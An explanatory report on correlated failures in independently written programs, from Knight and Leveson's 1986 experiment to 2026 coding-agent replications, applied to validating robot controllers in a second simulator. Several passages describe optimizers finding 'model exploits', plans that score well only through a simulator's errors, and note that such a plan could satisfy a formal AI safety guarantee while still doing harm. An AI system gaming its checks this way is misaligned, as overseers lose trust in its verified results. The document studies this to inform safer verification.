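# Correlated failures in independently written programs, and what they imply for checking plans in a second simulator

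## What does it mean to check a plan in a second simulator?

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately to make software more reliable, in the hope that the versions will not fail on the same inputs. Computer scientists have tested that hope in experiments since the 1980s. A common practice in robotics now depends on a similar hope. Engineers let a computer search for a plan in a fast, approximate simulator, run the best plan again in a separately built simulator, and only then try it in the real world. If the two simulators are seldom wrong about the same plan, a bad plan is unlikely to pass both.

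### Search, check and trial

Suppose an engineer wants a four-legged robot to walk. The plan is a controller, which roboticists also call a policy. It is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns recent sensor readings into joint commands many times a second. The engineer sets up a simulated robot on simulated ground and defines a score that goes up when the robot keeps to the commanded speed and down when it falls. A program called an optimizer then repeatedly alters the controller and keeps the changes that raise the score.

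The search takes so many attempts that the simulator has to be fast, and it gains speed by leaving things out. Suppose it simplifies ground contact by treating each foot as a point, the floor as hard and even, and friction as the same everywhere. This report calls an approximate simulator of this kind the fast model.

The engineer then takes the best controller from the fast model and runs it, unchanged, in a higher-fidelity simulator, a slower program that represents the world in more detail. It might give the foot a shape and a soft sole and let the friction vary across the floor. At this stage the engineer only checks whether the robot stays up and goes where it should, and doesn't search for a better controller. If the robot falls, the controller goes back for more training, perhaps with different settings. If it walks, the next step is a trial on the real robot, where a fall can break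 something.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Booster Lab*, followed this order with the Booster T1, a humanoid. They trained its controller in the simulator Isaac Lab, then replayed it in MuJoCo, which has a different dynamics engine. They ran it in a third simulator, Webots, before putting it on the robot, which walked at up to 1 metre per second and ran at up to 2. *Learning Multi-Skill Legged Locomotion Using Conditional Adversarial Motion Priors* (2025) describes much the same sequence for a quadruped, with tests in the simulators Gazebo and MuJoCo before the controller ran on a real Unitree Go2. In *Learning Expressive Humanoid Locomotion from Monocular Runway Videos for Robot Fashion Shows* (2026), the team used MuJoCo to check balance, tracking and joint behaviour before the hardware moved. They still attached loose safety belts to the robot for the real walk.

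A simulator is sometimes called "higher-fidelity" more for the role it plays than for its measured fidelity. The MuJoCo model in *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) represents the robot's closed mechanical linkages in full, and its builders validated it against hardware, but they chose MuJoCo partly because it needs less computing power. They also trained the final controller in it. That may well produce a better controller, but a check in MuJoCo is then no longer independent of the search.

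### Plans that work only in the model

The middle step is meant to catch model exploits, which are plans that score well only because the model is wrong about them. Suppose the fast model has an error in its friction calculation, so that a foot meeting the floor at a shallow angle grips when it should slide. A controller that drags its feet at that angle gets extra push from the error. The optimizer keeps this controller because it selects plans only by score, and the score is the same whether the speed comes from good mechanics or a simulator error. On a real floor, the feet slide and the robot falls.

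Such errors could plausibly arise when objects make contact. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) documents cases in which a simulator flung an object away at the moment of contact. In one, a can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single physics step, while no part of the robot was touching it. The robot had placed the can correctly, so the error counted against the controller. A search that could gain from such a kick could exploit the same error.

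A plan can also exploit a simulator whose program has no mistakes. In *Dynamic Policy Learning for Legged Robot with Simplified Model Pretraining* (2025), a quadruped's backflip succeeded in a simplified model that treats the whole robot as a single rigid body. The program may have solved the model's equations perfectly, but they were wrong for a robot with heavy legs because they ignored that stretching the legs makes the robot harder to turn. When a real Unitree Go1 tried the backflip, it had too little angular momentum, rotated too slowly and landed on its back.

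A simulator that gives the legs their own mass would probably have shown that fall in advance, which is why engineers expect the check to work. An exploit depends on a particular error in the simpler model. A separately built simulator has errors too, but presumably different ones, so the exploit should stop working there. Relying on a single model is a known danger. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes direct transfer from a single nominal model as highly vulnerable to that model's uncertainties and biases.

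Second simulators do reject plans. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained controllers for the quadruped ANYmal D inside learned simulators, which are neural networks that predict the robot's next state, and then ran the controllers in a hand-built MuJoCo model. Controllers trained in the published network walked, but those trained in the networks that Singh built from scratch all fell over or stood still. One likely contributor is that the main training recording, 200 seconds of walking, contains no falls for a network to learn from. Singh did not test the controllers on a real ANYmal, so it is unknown how many of the rejected ones would have failed there and whether the accepted ones would have walked.

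Rejecting a good plan wastes work, but a false acceptance, in which a simulator passes a plan that would fail in the real world, is worse. Every model exploit is a false acceptance by the lower-fidelity simulator, so the value of a second check depends mainly on how often the higher-fidelity simulator passes the same bad plan. An error that makes both simulators do so is a shared error. In the Booster T1 work, an obvious place to look for one is the motor limits. Chen and colleagues measured the motors' torque and speed limits and built them into an adapted robot model, which they used for both training and validation. If a measurement was off, changing only the dynamics engine would not reveal it.

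Some proposals for AI safety rely on the same kind of check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems carry a quantitative guarantee that they meet a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 thesis for a programme at the UK research agency ARIA, envisages planning tools with "checkable guarantees relative to a formal model". A plan that exploits an error in the model could satisfy such a guarantee and still do harm, so it matters how much protection a second, separately built model would add.

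### N-version programming

Software engineers had met this problem long before. To guard against a component breaking down, hardware designers install three copies and use the output that the majority gives. Three copies of a program don't protect against a programmer's mistake, because each copy contains it. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed that separate groups, with no contact between them, each write the program from the same specification. Each resulting program is called a version. All the versions run on the same inputs, and another routine, the voter, collects their outputs and passes on the majority output. With three versions, the voter still passes on the correct output if one version is wrong.

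Two versions of a program cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote, but the disagreement can serve as an alarm. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes such a pair in the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310. The two programs run on different microprocessors, and if their outputs differ by more than a set threshold, the system disconnects after a short delay and the aircraft relies on backup procedures. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways used two programs for signalling, and any difference between their results turned the lights red. An engineer who checks a plan in two simulators follows the same rule, stopping if the results disagree and carrying on if they agree.

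Testing is an even closer parallel. Testing a program requires knowing the right answers, which are expensive to work out for complicated real-time software. Some advocates of N-version programming therefore recommended running two versions on many cases and treating the output as correct wherever they agreed. Others argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because voting would compensate, and Knight and Leveson cite a suggestion that firms could get their software by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

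All of this relies on Chen and Avizienis's central conjecture that writing programs separately makes identical faults in two or more versions much rarer. A fault is a mistake in the program text. A failure is a wrong output, or no output, on a particular input. A fault can remain in a program for years without causing a failure. For example, one version might calculate the load on each leg by dividing the robot's weight by the number of feet on the ground. This works until the robot jumps and the program divides by zero. Another team's version might keep using the last recorded load until a foot lands again. This is a different fault, but it also causes a failure while the robot is in the air.

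Two versions of a program have a coincident failure when both fail on the same input, whether or not their faults are alike. If one crashes and the other returns a wrong number, comparing their outputs still reveals a problem. But if the output is only pass or fail, as when a simulator is used to test a controller, two wrong answers are always identical, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

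The versions have failure independence if one version's failure on an input does not change the probability that another fails on it. That is, P(B fails | A fails) = P(B fails), where the bar means "given that". Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calls this a much stronger assumption than N-version programming needs. N-version programming assumes only that separate development produces diverse faults and so makes coincident failures less likely. The two leg-load programs have very different faults, but their failures are not independent, because both fail whenever the robot jumps.

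### What independence would buy

The stronger assumption is attractive because it lets engineers multiply. For any two checks A and B, whatever the relation between them,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A misses).

If A and B miss cases independently, the last factor is B's ordinary miss rate, so two checks that each miss 1 case in 1,000 together miss 1 in 1,000,000. Dalrymple and colleagues state the general rule that if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, their combined failure rate is at most 1/n². A majority vote among three versions reduces failures nearly as much. The majority is wrong only if at least two versions fail, so if each fails independently with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability at most 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 in a million when p is 1 in 1,000.

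It would be very hard to establish such a figure by direct testing, because nobody can drop a real robot on its back millions of times. Thousands of trials are enough to support a claim of one miss in a thousand, but a claim of one in a million takes millions.

If failures are not independent, the benefit depends on the last factor in the equation. For two simulators, this is the conditional false-acceptance rate, s, which is the probability that the second simulator passes a bad plan given that the first has passed it. Suppose a million bad controllers go through both simulators, and each simulator wrongly passes 1,000 of them.

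| s | Bad controllers that pass both |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independence) | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 2 | 500 |
| 1 (the same controllers fool both) | 1,000 |

The second simulator can thus cut the number of bad controllers a thousandfold or not at all. An engineer cannot find out which row applies by measuring each simulator's miss rate separately, because that rate is 1 in 1,000 in every row. The engineer has to count how many of the cases that got past the first simulator also get past the second.

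Knight and Leveson made that kind of count for programs and found far more coincident failures than there would be if the programs failed independently. Simulators differ from those programs in ways that could make the second check more or less reliable. Engineers build the second simulator to be better than the first, not just separate, but an optimizer has already picked the plan for its success in the first, which changes the odds of a coincident failure. Does building the simulators separately justify multiplying their failure probabilities? If not, how much evidence does passing the second simulator provide that the plan will work?

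## What did Knight and Leveson's experiment find?

John Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, designed their experiment to test the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Earlier work could not settle this. In two experiments, researchers treated agreement between two versions as a sign that both were right, so they could not have noticed a failure that the versions shared. Other experiments revealed common faults but were not designed to allow a statistical conclusion. Knight and Leveson needed many versions and the right output for a very large number of inputs.

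### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson chose a small anti-missile program that originally came from an aerospace company. It takes up to 100 points in a plane, representing radar echoes, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. It first checks fifteen "launch interceptor conditions". One holds if at least one set of three consecutive points doesn't fit inside a circle of a given radius, and another if at least one such set forms a triangle larger than a given area. The program then combines the fifteen answers in pairs, using "and" or "or" according to a table in the input, and derives a single decision from the results. The radius, area and other limits are also inputs, so they change from one run to the next.

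Twenty-seven students in senior and graduate computer science classes, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, each wrote the program in Pascal from the same specification. The Research Triangle Institute had used the problem in a smaller experiment and found ambiguities in its specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote the text with those in mind. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another but let them consult any book or mathematician, reasoning that two separate companies might well use the same textbooks. Students emailed their questions, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. By their own logs, the students spent an average of about 5 hours reading the specification, 16 designing and writing the program, and 27 debugging it.

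Each student received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs, with a different set for each program. A common set would have removed the same faults from all the versions, hiding some of the correlated failures the experiment was designed to detect.

The versions that passed ran on a million random inputs between May and September 1984, on fifteen computers. The radar points had coordinates between −40 and 40, rounded to the nearest 0.1 (Knight, 1987, *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*). Each input represented an unusual event on the radar. If such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million would take about twenty years.

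Knight and Leveson checked every version's outputs against those of a twenty-eighth, the "gold" program, which had run on several million inputs during the earlier experiment. For each input, a version had to produce 241 true-or-false values: a 15-by-15 table, a list of 15, and the launch decision. They recorded a failure if even one value differed from the gold program's, or if the version crashed. The gold program might have had faults too, but six versions agreed with it on all million inputs, so if any of its outputs were wrong, those six versions gave the same wrong outputs.

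### How often the versions failed together

Six of the twenty-seven versions agreed with the gold program on every input, and the other twenty-one were right on more than 99 percent of the inputs. The average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000 inputs. Most of the versions were more reliable than their programmers had guessed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

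Some coincident failures happen by chance, and Knight and Leveson worked out how many to expect. Let p1, p2 and so on up to p27 be the failure rates of the versions. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

P0 = (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − p27).

For the probability that only version 1 fails, replace the factor (1 − p1) by p1. Doing this for each version in turn and adding up the results gives the probability that exactly one fails:

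P1 = P0 × [p1/(1 − p1) + p2/(1 − p2) + … + p27/(1 − p27)].

The remainder, Pmore = 1 − P0 − P1, is the probability that two or more fail. Their published failure counts for the individual versions add up to 18,962. Putting those counts into the formulas gives P0 = 0.981165, P1 = 0.018708 and Pmore = 0.000127. If the versions failed independently, about 127 inputs would have caused coincident failures, but the experiment produced ten times as many.

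| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs expected under independence | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 981,165 | 983,539 |
| 1 | 18,708 | 15,206 |
| 2 | 126 | 551 |
| 3 or more | fewer than 1 | 704 |

The excess is largest in the bottom row. There were 704 inputs on which at least three versions failed, whereas chance would produce a triple failure about once in two million inputs. More inputs than expected also had no failures, because the 18,962 failures were clustered on fewer inputs.

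Even with independent versions, the number of coincident failures would vary somewhat from one set of a million inputs to another. Its standard deviation would be about 11. Knight and Leveson measured the excess in those units:

z = (K − nPmore) / √(nPmore(1 − Pmore)),

where n is the number of inputs, 1,000,000, and K is the number on which two or more versions failed, 1,255. If the versions were independent, z would exceed 2.33 in only one experiment in a hundred. They obtained 100.51 and rejected independence.

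A z of 100 leaves no real doubt that the failures were dependent, but it is a poor measure of how strongly, because z grows with the number of inputs. An engineer using one version to check another needs to know how often the second fails when the first has failed, which is the counterpart of the rate s for simulators. For a failure picked at random from the 18,962 and a second version picked at random from the other twenty-six, the published counts give a rate of about 1 in 54. If the versions failed independently, it would be about 1 in 1,900. A second version would therefore have exposed roughly 98 percent of failures, which is a good deal of protection, but an engineer who multiplied the two failure rates would have underestimated how often both versions fail by a factor of about 36.

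Individual pairs differed widely from that average. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. An engineer who used version 20 to check version 8 would have gained nothing. Similarly, version 7 failed on 71 inputs, and versions 12 and 14 both failed on all 71. But version 22, the least reliable with 9,656 failures, shared 15 with version 6, when 11 would be expected by chance.

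Each of the pairs just mentioned includes one version from each university, and in a preliminary analysis Knight and Leveson found that every common fault involved versions from both. Shared teachers therefore seem unlikely to explain why students made the same mistakes.

### The faults behind the failures

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs. Some were slips that only one programmer made. One version, for example, had y[i] instead of y[j] in a function call, so it used the wrong coordinate for a point. This error caused failures on only 1,297 of the million inputs. But about half of the faults involved two or more programs, and these tended to be more obscure.

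In the first, four of the twenty-seven programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this is harmless, since between 0 and 180 degrees a larger angle always has a smaller cosine. But near 0 and 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes, and all the programs had to compare numbers with a supplied function that used only the first six significant digits. Suppose a program has to test whether an angle of 3.14109 radians, formed by three points, is less than 3.14139. Six digits are enough to distinguish the angles. But their cosines are about −0.99999987 and −0.99999998, which both round to −1.00000, so a program that compares cosines treats the angles as equal.

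Knight and Leveson had supplied the comparison function because, in the earlier experiment, rounding had led programs that did the same sum in different orders to produce different results. But Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that when versions compare the results of finite-precision calculations, nothing can guarantee that they will reach consistent results. Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis rather than to the specification.

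The second fault is a missed case in determining whether three points lie on a straight line, as the program is required to do. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points between the lines to the other two. The angle is 0 if the other two points are on the same side of the first, and 180 degrees if they are on opposite sides. The three points are on a line in both cases, but more than one programmer checked only for 0.

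This fault caused one version to fail on 231 inputs and another on only 37, because the rest of their algorithms differed. All 37 were among the 231. If the two versions had failed independently at those rates, the expected number of shared inputs would have been less than 0.01.

In this example, the protection also depends on which program checks the other. If the version with 37 failures did the work and the version with 231 checked it, the check would miss all 37. With the roles reversed, the check would miss 37 of 231, or 16 percent. The same can happen with two simulators, so the rate s applies only to the order in which they are used. An engineer who measures how often the higher-fidelity simulator passes the fast model's bad plans still doesn't know how often the fast model would pass the higher-fidelity simulator's bad plans.

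The two faults behaved very differently. The cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions that had it, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Programmers can evidently make the same mistake without their programs often failing together. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures back to the program texts and found that apparently different logical errors also caused correlated failures, because certain special cases among the inputs are hard to handle in several parts of the solution. By Bishop's count, no single fault appeared in more than four versions, but five or more versions failed together on 119 inputs, so at least two different faults must have coincided on each of those inputs.

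Faults like these easily pass an acceptance test. A program that fails on 231 inputs in a million has about a 95 percent chance of passing 200 random tests. Knight mapped the failing inputs for two of the faults by varying two coordinates and holding the rest fixed. Both times the failing inputs formed a solid patch, but one patch was so much smaller that he had to map it in steps of a millionth, compared with 0.2 for the other.

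### What a majority vote was still worth

Voting still reduced failures even though the versions' failures were dependent. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson gave an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for a majority vote among three, which is about 18 times lower. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini recalculated the improvement from the same data with more decimal places in *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000) and got 19.

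If each version failed independently with probability p = 0.0007, the majority of three would fail with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 0.0000015. That is about 480 times lower than a single version's failure rate. Over the million inputs, an average single version failed about 700 times and an average trio about 37 times. If failures had been independent, the trio would have been expected to fail only once or twice.

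Part of the actual gain came from one bad program. Version 22 accounts for half of all the failures, and it mostly failed alone, so two sound versions could outvote it. When Littlewood and colleagues removed it from the data, the average failure rate of a single version fell by half, to 0.00035, but the majority's rate fell only from 0.000037 to 0.000032, so the gain from voting dropped from a factor of 19 to 11. If the versions had failed independently, the gain should have risen to more than 900, because more reliable versions are less likely to fail together by chance. As they kept removing the worst remaining version, the gain fell to 7 and later rose, unevenly, to as high as 92. An engineer with a different set of programs could not assume that voting would cut the failure rate by a factor of 18, or by any other fixed factor.

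### The dispute with Avizienis's group

Most of the criticism came from Avizienis, the co-inventor of N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that a better development process would have produced different results. Knight and Leveson sounded irritated in their reply, calling one of Avizienis's statements "truly outrageous", but they addressed the objections one at a time.

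The broadest objection was that Knight and Leveson had not practised N-version programming at all. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes it as a controlled process in which a coordinating team answers all questions in writing and the programming teams may not communicate directly. The coordinators keep records so that they can later search for "fault leaks", routes by which a mistake might have passed between teams. He wrote in 1989 that, by this standard, the experiment had assessed only a "casual programming process".

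Knight and Leveson replied that N-version programming had always meant writing several versions independently, and that they had done this. Avizienis's own article supports them, since its definition is nearly the same as the original. They also had a good answer on isolation. Questions had gone through email, many of the students were 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other, and the correlated failures involved versions from both universities. It is hard to see how a stricter protocol could have isolated the students further.

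Their answer is weaker on Avizienis's call for the teams to also use different algorithms, programming languages and tools wherever practical. All twenty-seven students wrote in Pascal. Knight and Leveson left the choice of algorithm open, and they thought the versions differed a great deal in structure and method, but they had no measure of diversity to prove it. The experiment therefore cannot show what imposing differences on the teams would have achieved. Brilliant and colleagues concluded from the faults that minor changes in the development environment would not have made much difference.

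A second complaint was about the programmers. Joseph dismissed the experiment as a classroom assignment, and Avizienis and Lyu noted that their own programmers worked in pairs, for a salary, during a twelve-week summer. Knight and Leveson agreed that professionals might have produced different results, but replied that the other university experiments had also used students, and that they could not see why a summer salary would prevent similar mistakes. They thought it reasonable to suppose that students' errors would be more random than professionals', in which case an experiment with professionals would find more coincident failures, but they offered no data for this. They did cite one participant at Irvine with more than ten years of professional programming experience, whose faults caused failures that correlated with those of a Virginia student with no professional experience. This is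 only one case, and twenty-one of the programmers had less than a year of work experience outside their degrees.

Avizienis and Lyu also considered the problem too small to give the versions room to differ. They contrasted Knight and Leveson's 6-page specification, which a student could implement in 327 lines, with the 64 pages and at least 1,250 lines of their own flight control experiment at UCLA. Knight and Leveson considered both programs small, since software engineers call a program medium-sized at 50,000 to 100,000 lines. They had deliberately kept their specification short by leaving out how to solve the problem. The UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms, variables and data structures, and the UCLA team had itself reported that overspecified parts of it had limited diversity.

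This is a fair reply to the claim about diversity, but the size of the programs still matters. Knight and Leveson noted in the original paper that many faults in large systems arise where components connect, so their results apply only to duplicating small pieces of such a system. They added that few projects could afford to duplicate more than the most critical pieces.

Joseph found 200 acceptance tests completely unacceptable for software on which lives depend, and Kelly suggested that the related faults were there because nobody had tested the versions systematically. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their own programs, and that the 200 inputs only checked that each program was fit for the experiment. They had deliberately kept the number low to avoid removing the faults they wanted to study. They also defended the quality of the programs by comparing their average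 failure rate of 0.0007 with the rate of 0.27 in an experiment by Kelly, although they conceded that Kelly may have picked difficult inputs on purpose.

Further testing might not have removed the faults that cause coincident failures, which are the more important ones here. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find such faults. They suggest that test designers may overlook the same special cases as programmers. This explanation is plausible, but one study of eight programs is not much evidence for it.

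Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted a three-version system as having failed whenever two of its versions failed on the same input, even if the two outputs were wrong in different ways. In that case, a voter would find no majority and would pass on no wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it gives no output when somebody needs one. They had also repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 values, as critics had suggested, and got the same results. This is not very surprising, because two versions that are both wrong about a true-or-false value must give the same answer.

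Finally, Avizienis and Lyu argued that their own experiment had given a different result. The UCLA team found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed from its six flight control programs before acceptance, and one more among the five faults that later testing uncovered. Knight and Leveson objected that these are counts of faults, whereas independence is a property of failures, and that the team had published no failure rates. In their own data, the four programs with the cosine fault seldom failed together because of it, while programs with quite different faults did fail together. A count of identical faults could therefore overstate or understate how often programs fail together. Knight and Leveson could also point out that a NASA-led group that included Kelly had by then rejected independence for twenty other programs. In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment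 with programs written by language models, according to Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026).

### How far Knight and Leveson took the result

Some of the dispute was over claims that Knight and Leveson had not made. In their 1986 paper, they limited their conclusion to the one application they had used, the launch interceptor problem, and wrote that they did not know whether it would extend to other programs. Bishop points out that the problem's specification contains an unusually large number of "or" operations, which can mask an error on most inputs and let it affect the output on the same few inputs in every version. In his view, that could make the problem "something of a 'worst case'" in this respect. If he is right, programs for other tasks may well show a smaller excess of shared failures over chance.

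Knight and Leveson also said their result did not mean that N-version programming does not work or that nobody should use it. A system might still reach the reliability it needs with more versions, provided its designers predict the benefit with a model that allows for coincident failures. They advised waiting for more evidence before relying on the method in systems where a failure could kill people.

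Knight and Leveson's reply quotes the 1986 paper as giving this advice for systems whose reliability analysis assumed independence. That assumption can make a system appear to meet a safety requirement when it doesn't. The US aviation authority requires failures of critical aircraft systems to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means at most one in a billion hours of operation, or one in a billion landings for a system used only during landing. Suppose two landing programs each fail once in 100,000 landings. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in ten billion landings, a tenth of the limit. If they failed together 36 times as often as chance predicts, like the average pair among the twenty-seven programs, the rate would be about 3.6 in a billion, which exceeds the limit.

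## Did later experiments, including programs written by AI agents, find the same?

Knight and Leveson advised waiting for more evidence, and most later research agrees with their result. Separately written programs still failed together more often than they would by chance, but adding a second or third program usually helped. The reduction in the failure rate ranged from a factor of two to a factor of several hundred.

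### An aircraft sensor program, written twice

In 1985 NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored an experiment with a harder task, in which sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified twenty versions of an aerospace program. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) analysed those versions. Knight and his critic Kelly were both co-authors.

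The program works out a vehicle's acceleration from eight accelerometers. These are more than it needs, so it has to notice which ones have failed and leave them out. After two rounds of testing, each version ran on about 900,000 inputs. Littlewood and colleagues later took the results for six situations and averaged them over all the versions and over all possible groups of three. Their figures, converted to failures per million inputs, are:

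| Sensors already failed | Does another fail during the run? | Single version | Majority of three | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 73 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 0 | Yes | 472 | 140 | 3.4 |
| 1 | No | 38 | 18 | 2.1 |
| 1 | Yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64 |
| 2 | No | 83 | 17 | 4.9 |
| 2 | Yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 |

Voting helped in every situation, but in four of the six it cut the failure rate by less than a factor of five. In the first row, if three versions each failed independently on 73 inputs in a million, the majority would be wrong on about one input in 60 million. It was actually wrong on 17 in a million, about a thousand times as often.

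Bishop attributes the poor result largely to near-identical faults, which arose because programmers misunderstood the specification or the problem itself. The specification had errors and gaps, and the teams asked an average of 150 questions each. But two quite different faults in the part of the program that detects bad sensors also caused many coincident failures. A version that uses one sensor too many and a version that uses one too few will both get the acceleration wrong, and are likely to do so just when a sensor's status changes.

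In 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote the same program again, in C and from a corrected specification. Three years later, Cai, Lyu and Vouk compared the two experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Some of the mistakes that testers caught before the final trials were the same, despite the gap of 17 years and the change of country and programming language. For example, eleven of the American teams and four of the Hong Kong teams forgot to make the program keep only the lowest 12 bits of each sensor reading, as required.

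The finished Hong Kong programs were much more reliable. Thirty of the 34 got all of the final 100,000 inputs right, and the other four failed on 2, 618, 1,351 and 2,760 inputs. If those four had failed independently, at least two of them would have failed on the same input about 62 times. This happened 57 times, so the total is not evidence that their failures were dependent.

Individual pairs, however, differed from chance. Versions 22 and 34 failed together on 25 inputs, compared with 8 expected by chance. Versions 22 and 29 never failed together, though 17 joint failures were expected by chance. Version 29 failed only in exceptional situations outside the six in the table, where version 22 seldom failed. The excess in one pair happened to cancel the shortfall in the other, so an engineer who multiplied failure rates would have estimated the total roughly correctly but misjudged particular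 pairs.

Cai and colleagues estimate that voting among three of their versions cuts failures by a factor of 900 to 20,000, but their calculation contains an error. They divide the 57 coincident failures by the number of possible trios, 5,984, but each pair of versions belongs to 32 trios, so each coincident failure should count 32 times. After this correction, the average trio fails about 0.3 times in 100,000 inputs and the average single version 139 times, a reduction by a factor of about 460. This is still far better than in the NASA experiment, mainly because so few of the versions failed at all.

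For the NASA versions, Cai and colleagues report a gain from voting of 80 to 330, while Bishop reports a gain of only 4. Bishop's figure is easier to believe. Cai and colleagues put the failure rate of a single version at 0.069, but they also report almost 100,000 failures across twenty versions on 920,746 inputs, which is a rate of about 0.005 per version. Starting from too high a rate makes voting look more effective than it was.

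### Thousands of programs from an online judge

With 20 or 34 versions, a few bad programs can dominate the result. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Van der Meulen (2008) avoided this problem by using programs submitted to the Online Judge, a University of Valladolid website that sets programming problems and marks the answers automatically. Most of the programmers were about university age, and they came from all over the world.

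Van der Meulen studied one problem in most detail. It uses sequences of whole numbers in which an odd number is multiplied by 3 and increased by 1 to give the next number, and an even number is halved, until the sequence reaches 1. The sequence starting from 22 has 16 numbers. The program receives two numbers and has to report the length of the longest sequence that starts anywhere between them. Van der Meulen ran the programs on all 2,500 pairs of numbers from 1 to 50. He used each author's first attempt, before the website's marking could lead the author to correct it.

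People got this small program wrong in more than a thousand different ways, but a few mistakes were very common. In about a third of the first attempts in the analysed groups, programmers assumed that the first number was the smaller one, although the problem doesn't state this.

Van der Meulen then calculated how much a second program would help if both came at random from the same pool and the pair failed only when both programs were wrong. The gain from the second program is

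P(A fails) / P(A and B fail) = 1 / P(B fails | A fails).

This is the counterpart of 1/s for two simulators. He removed the worst programs from the pool step by step and repeated the calculation to see how the gain changes with reliability.

With unreliable programs, the gain was close to what it would be if failures were independent. But once the average failure rate fell below about 5 in 1,000, the gain levelled off at roughly 100, meaning that the second program failed on about 1 in 100 of the inputs on which the first failed. If failures were independent, programs that fail once in 10,000 inputs would give a gain of 10,000. Making both programs ten times more reliable would therefore make the pair about ten times more reliable, rather than the hundred times expected with independent failures.

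One of the rarer mistakes shows why the gain can stop growing. Some programs check whether they have reached 1 only after taking a step, so when they start from 1 they go through 4 and 2 before returning to 1, and count too many numbers. This affects the answer only if the range contains 1 and no number with a longer sequence, which is true of just three of the 2,500 inputs: 1 and 1, 1 and 2, and 2 and 1. A program with only this mistake is right on more than 99.8 percent of inputs, but another program with the same mistake fails on the same three.

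Choosing programs written in different languages helped a little. Programmers seldom made mistakes in setting the limits of a "for" loop in Pascal, but made many in C and C++. Using different languages did not protect against mistakes about the problem itself. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) extended the analysis to 89,402 programs for sixty other problems and still found a benefit from using different languages, but it appeared to be small.

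These programs are much shorter than real control software, and nobody supervised the people who wrote them, so engineers can't assume that the figure of 100 applies to other programs, let alone to simulators. The levelling off is more useful, because it shows that a second check doesn't necessarily get better at catching the first program's failures as both become more reliable.

### Knight and Leveson's task, given to coding agents

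The main obstacle to N-version programming was always the cost of having several teams write the same program, but AI has made extra versions cheap. A coding agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness, that lets it write files, run programs and correct its own errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave such agents the original launch interceptor specification.

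The experiment used 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several Qwen models, in five harnesses: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Each model had to write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts in all. The agents received the specification, fifteen examples and a comparison function, but no hints on how to solve the problem.

As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Forty-eight passed, and in the other 21 cases, twelve agents failed to deliver what was required, five programs crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong output. The 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs. Ron and colleagues compared all 241 output values with those of a reference program they had written and checked with 82 tests of its parts.

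| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per version | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs with coincident failures, expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs with coincident failures, observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' programs were more reliable on average, and over half of them never failed. But on 429 inputs at least two programs failed, compared with the 115.36 inputs expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues applied Knight and Leveson's statistic, obtained a z of 29.20, and rejected independence, as Knight and Leveson had in 1986.

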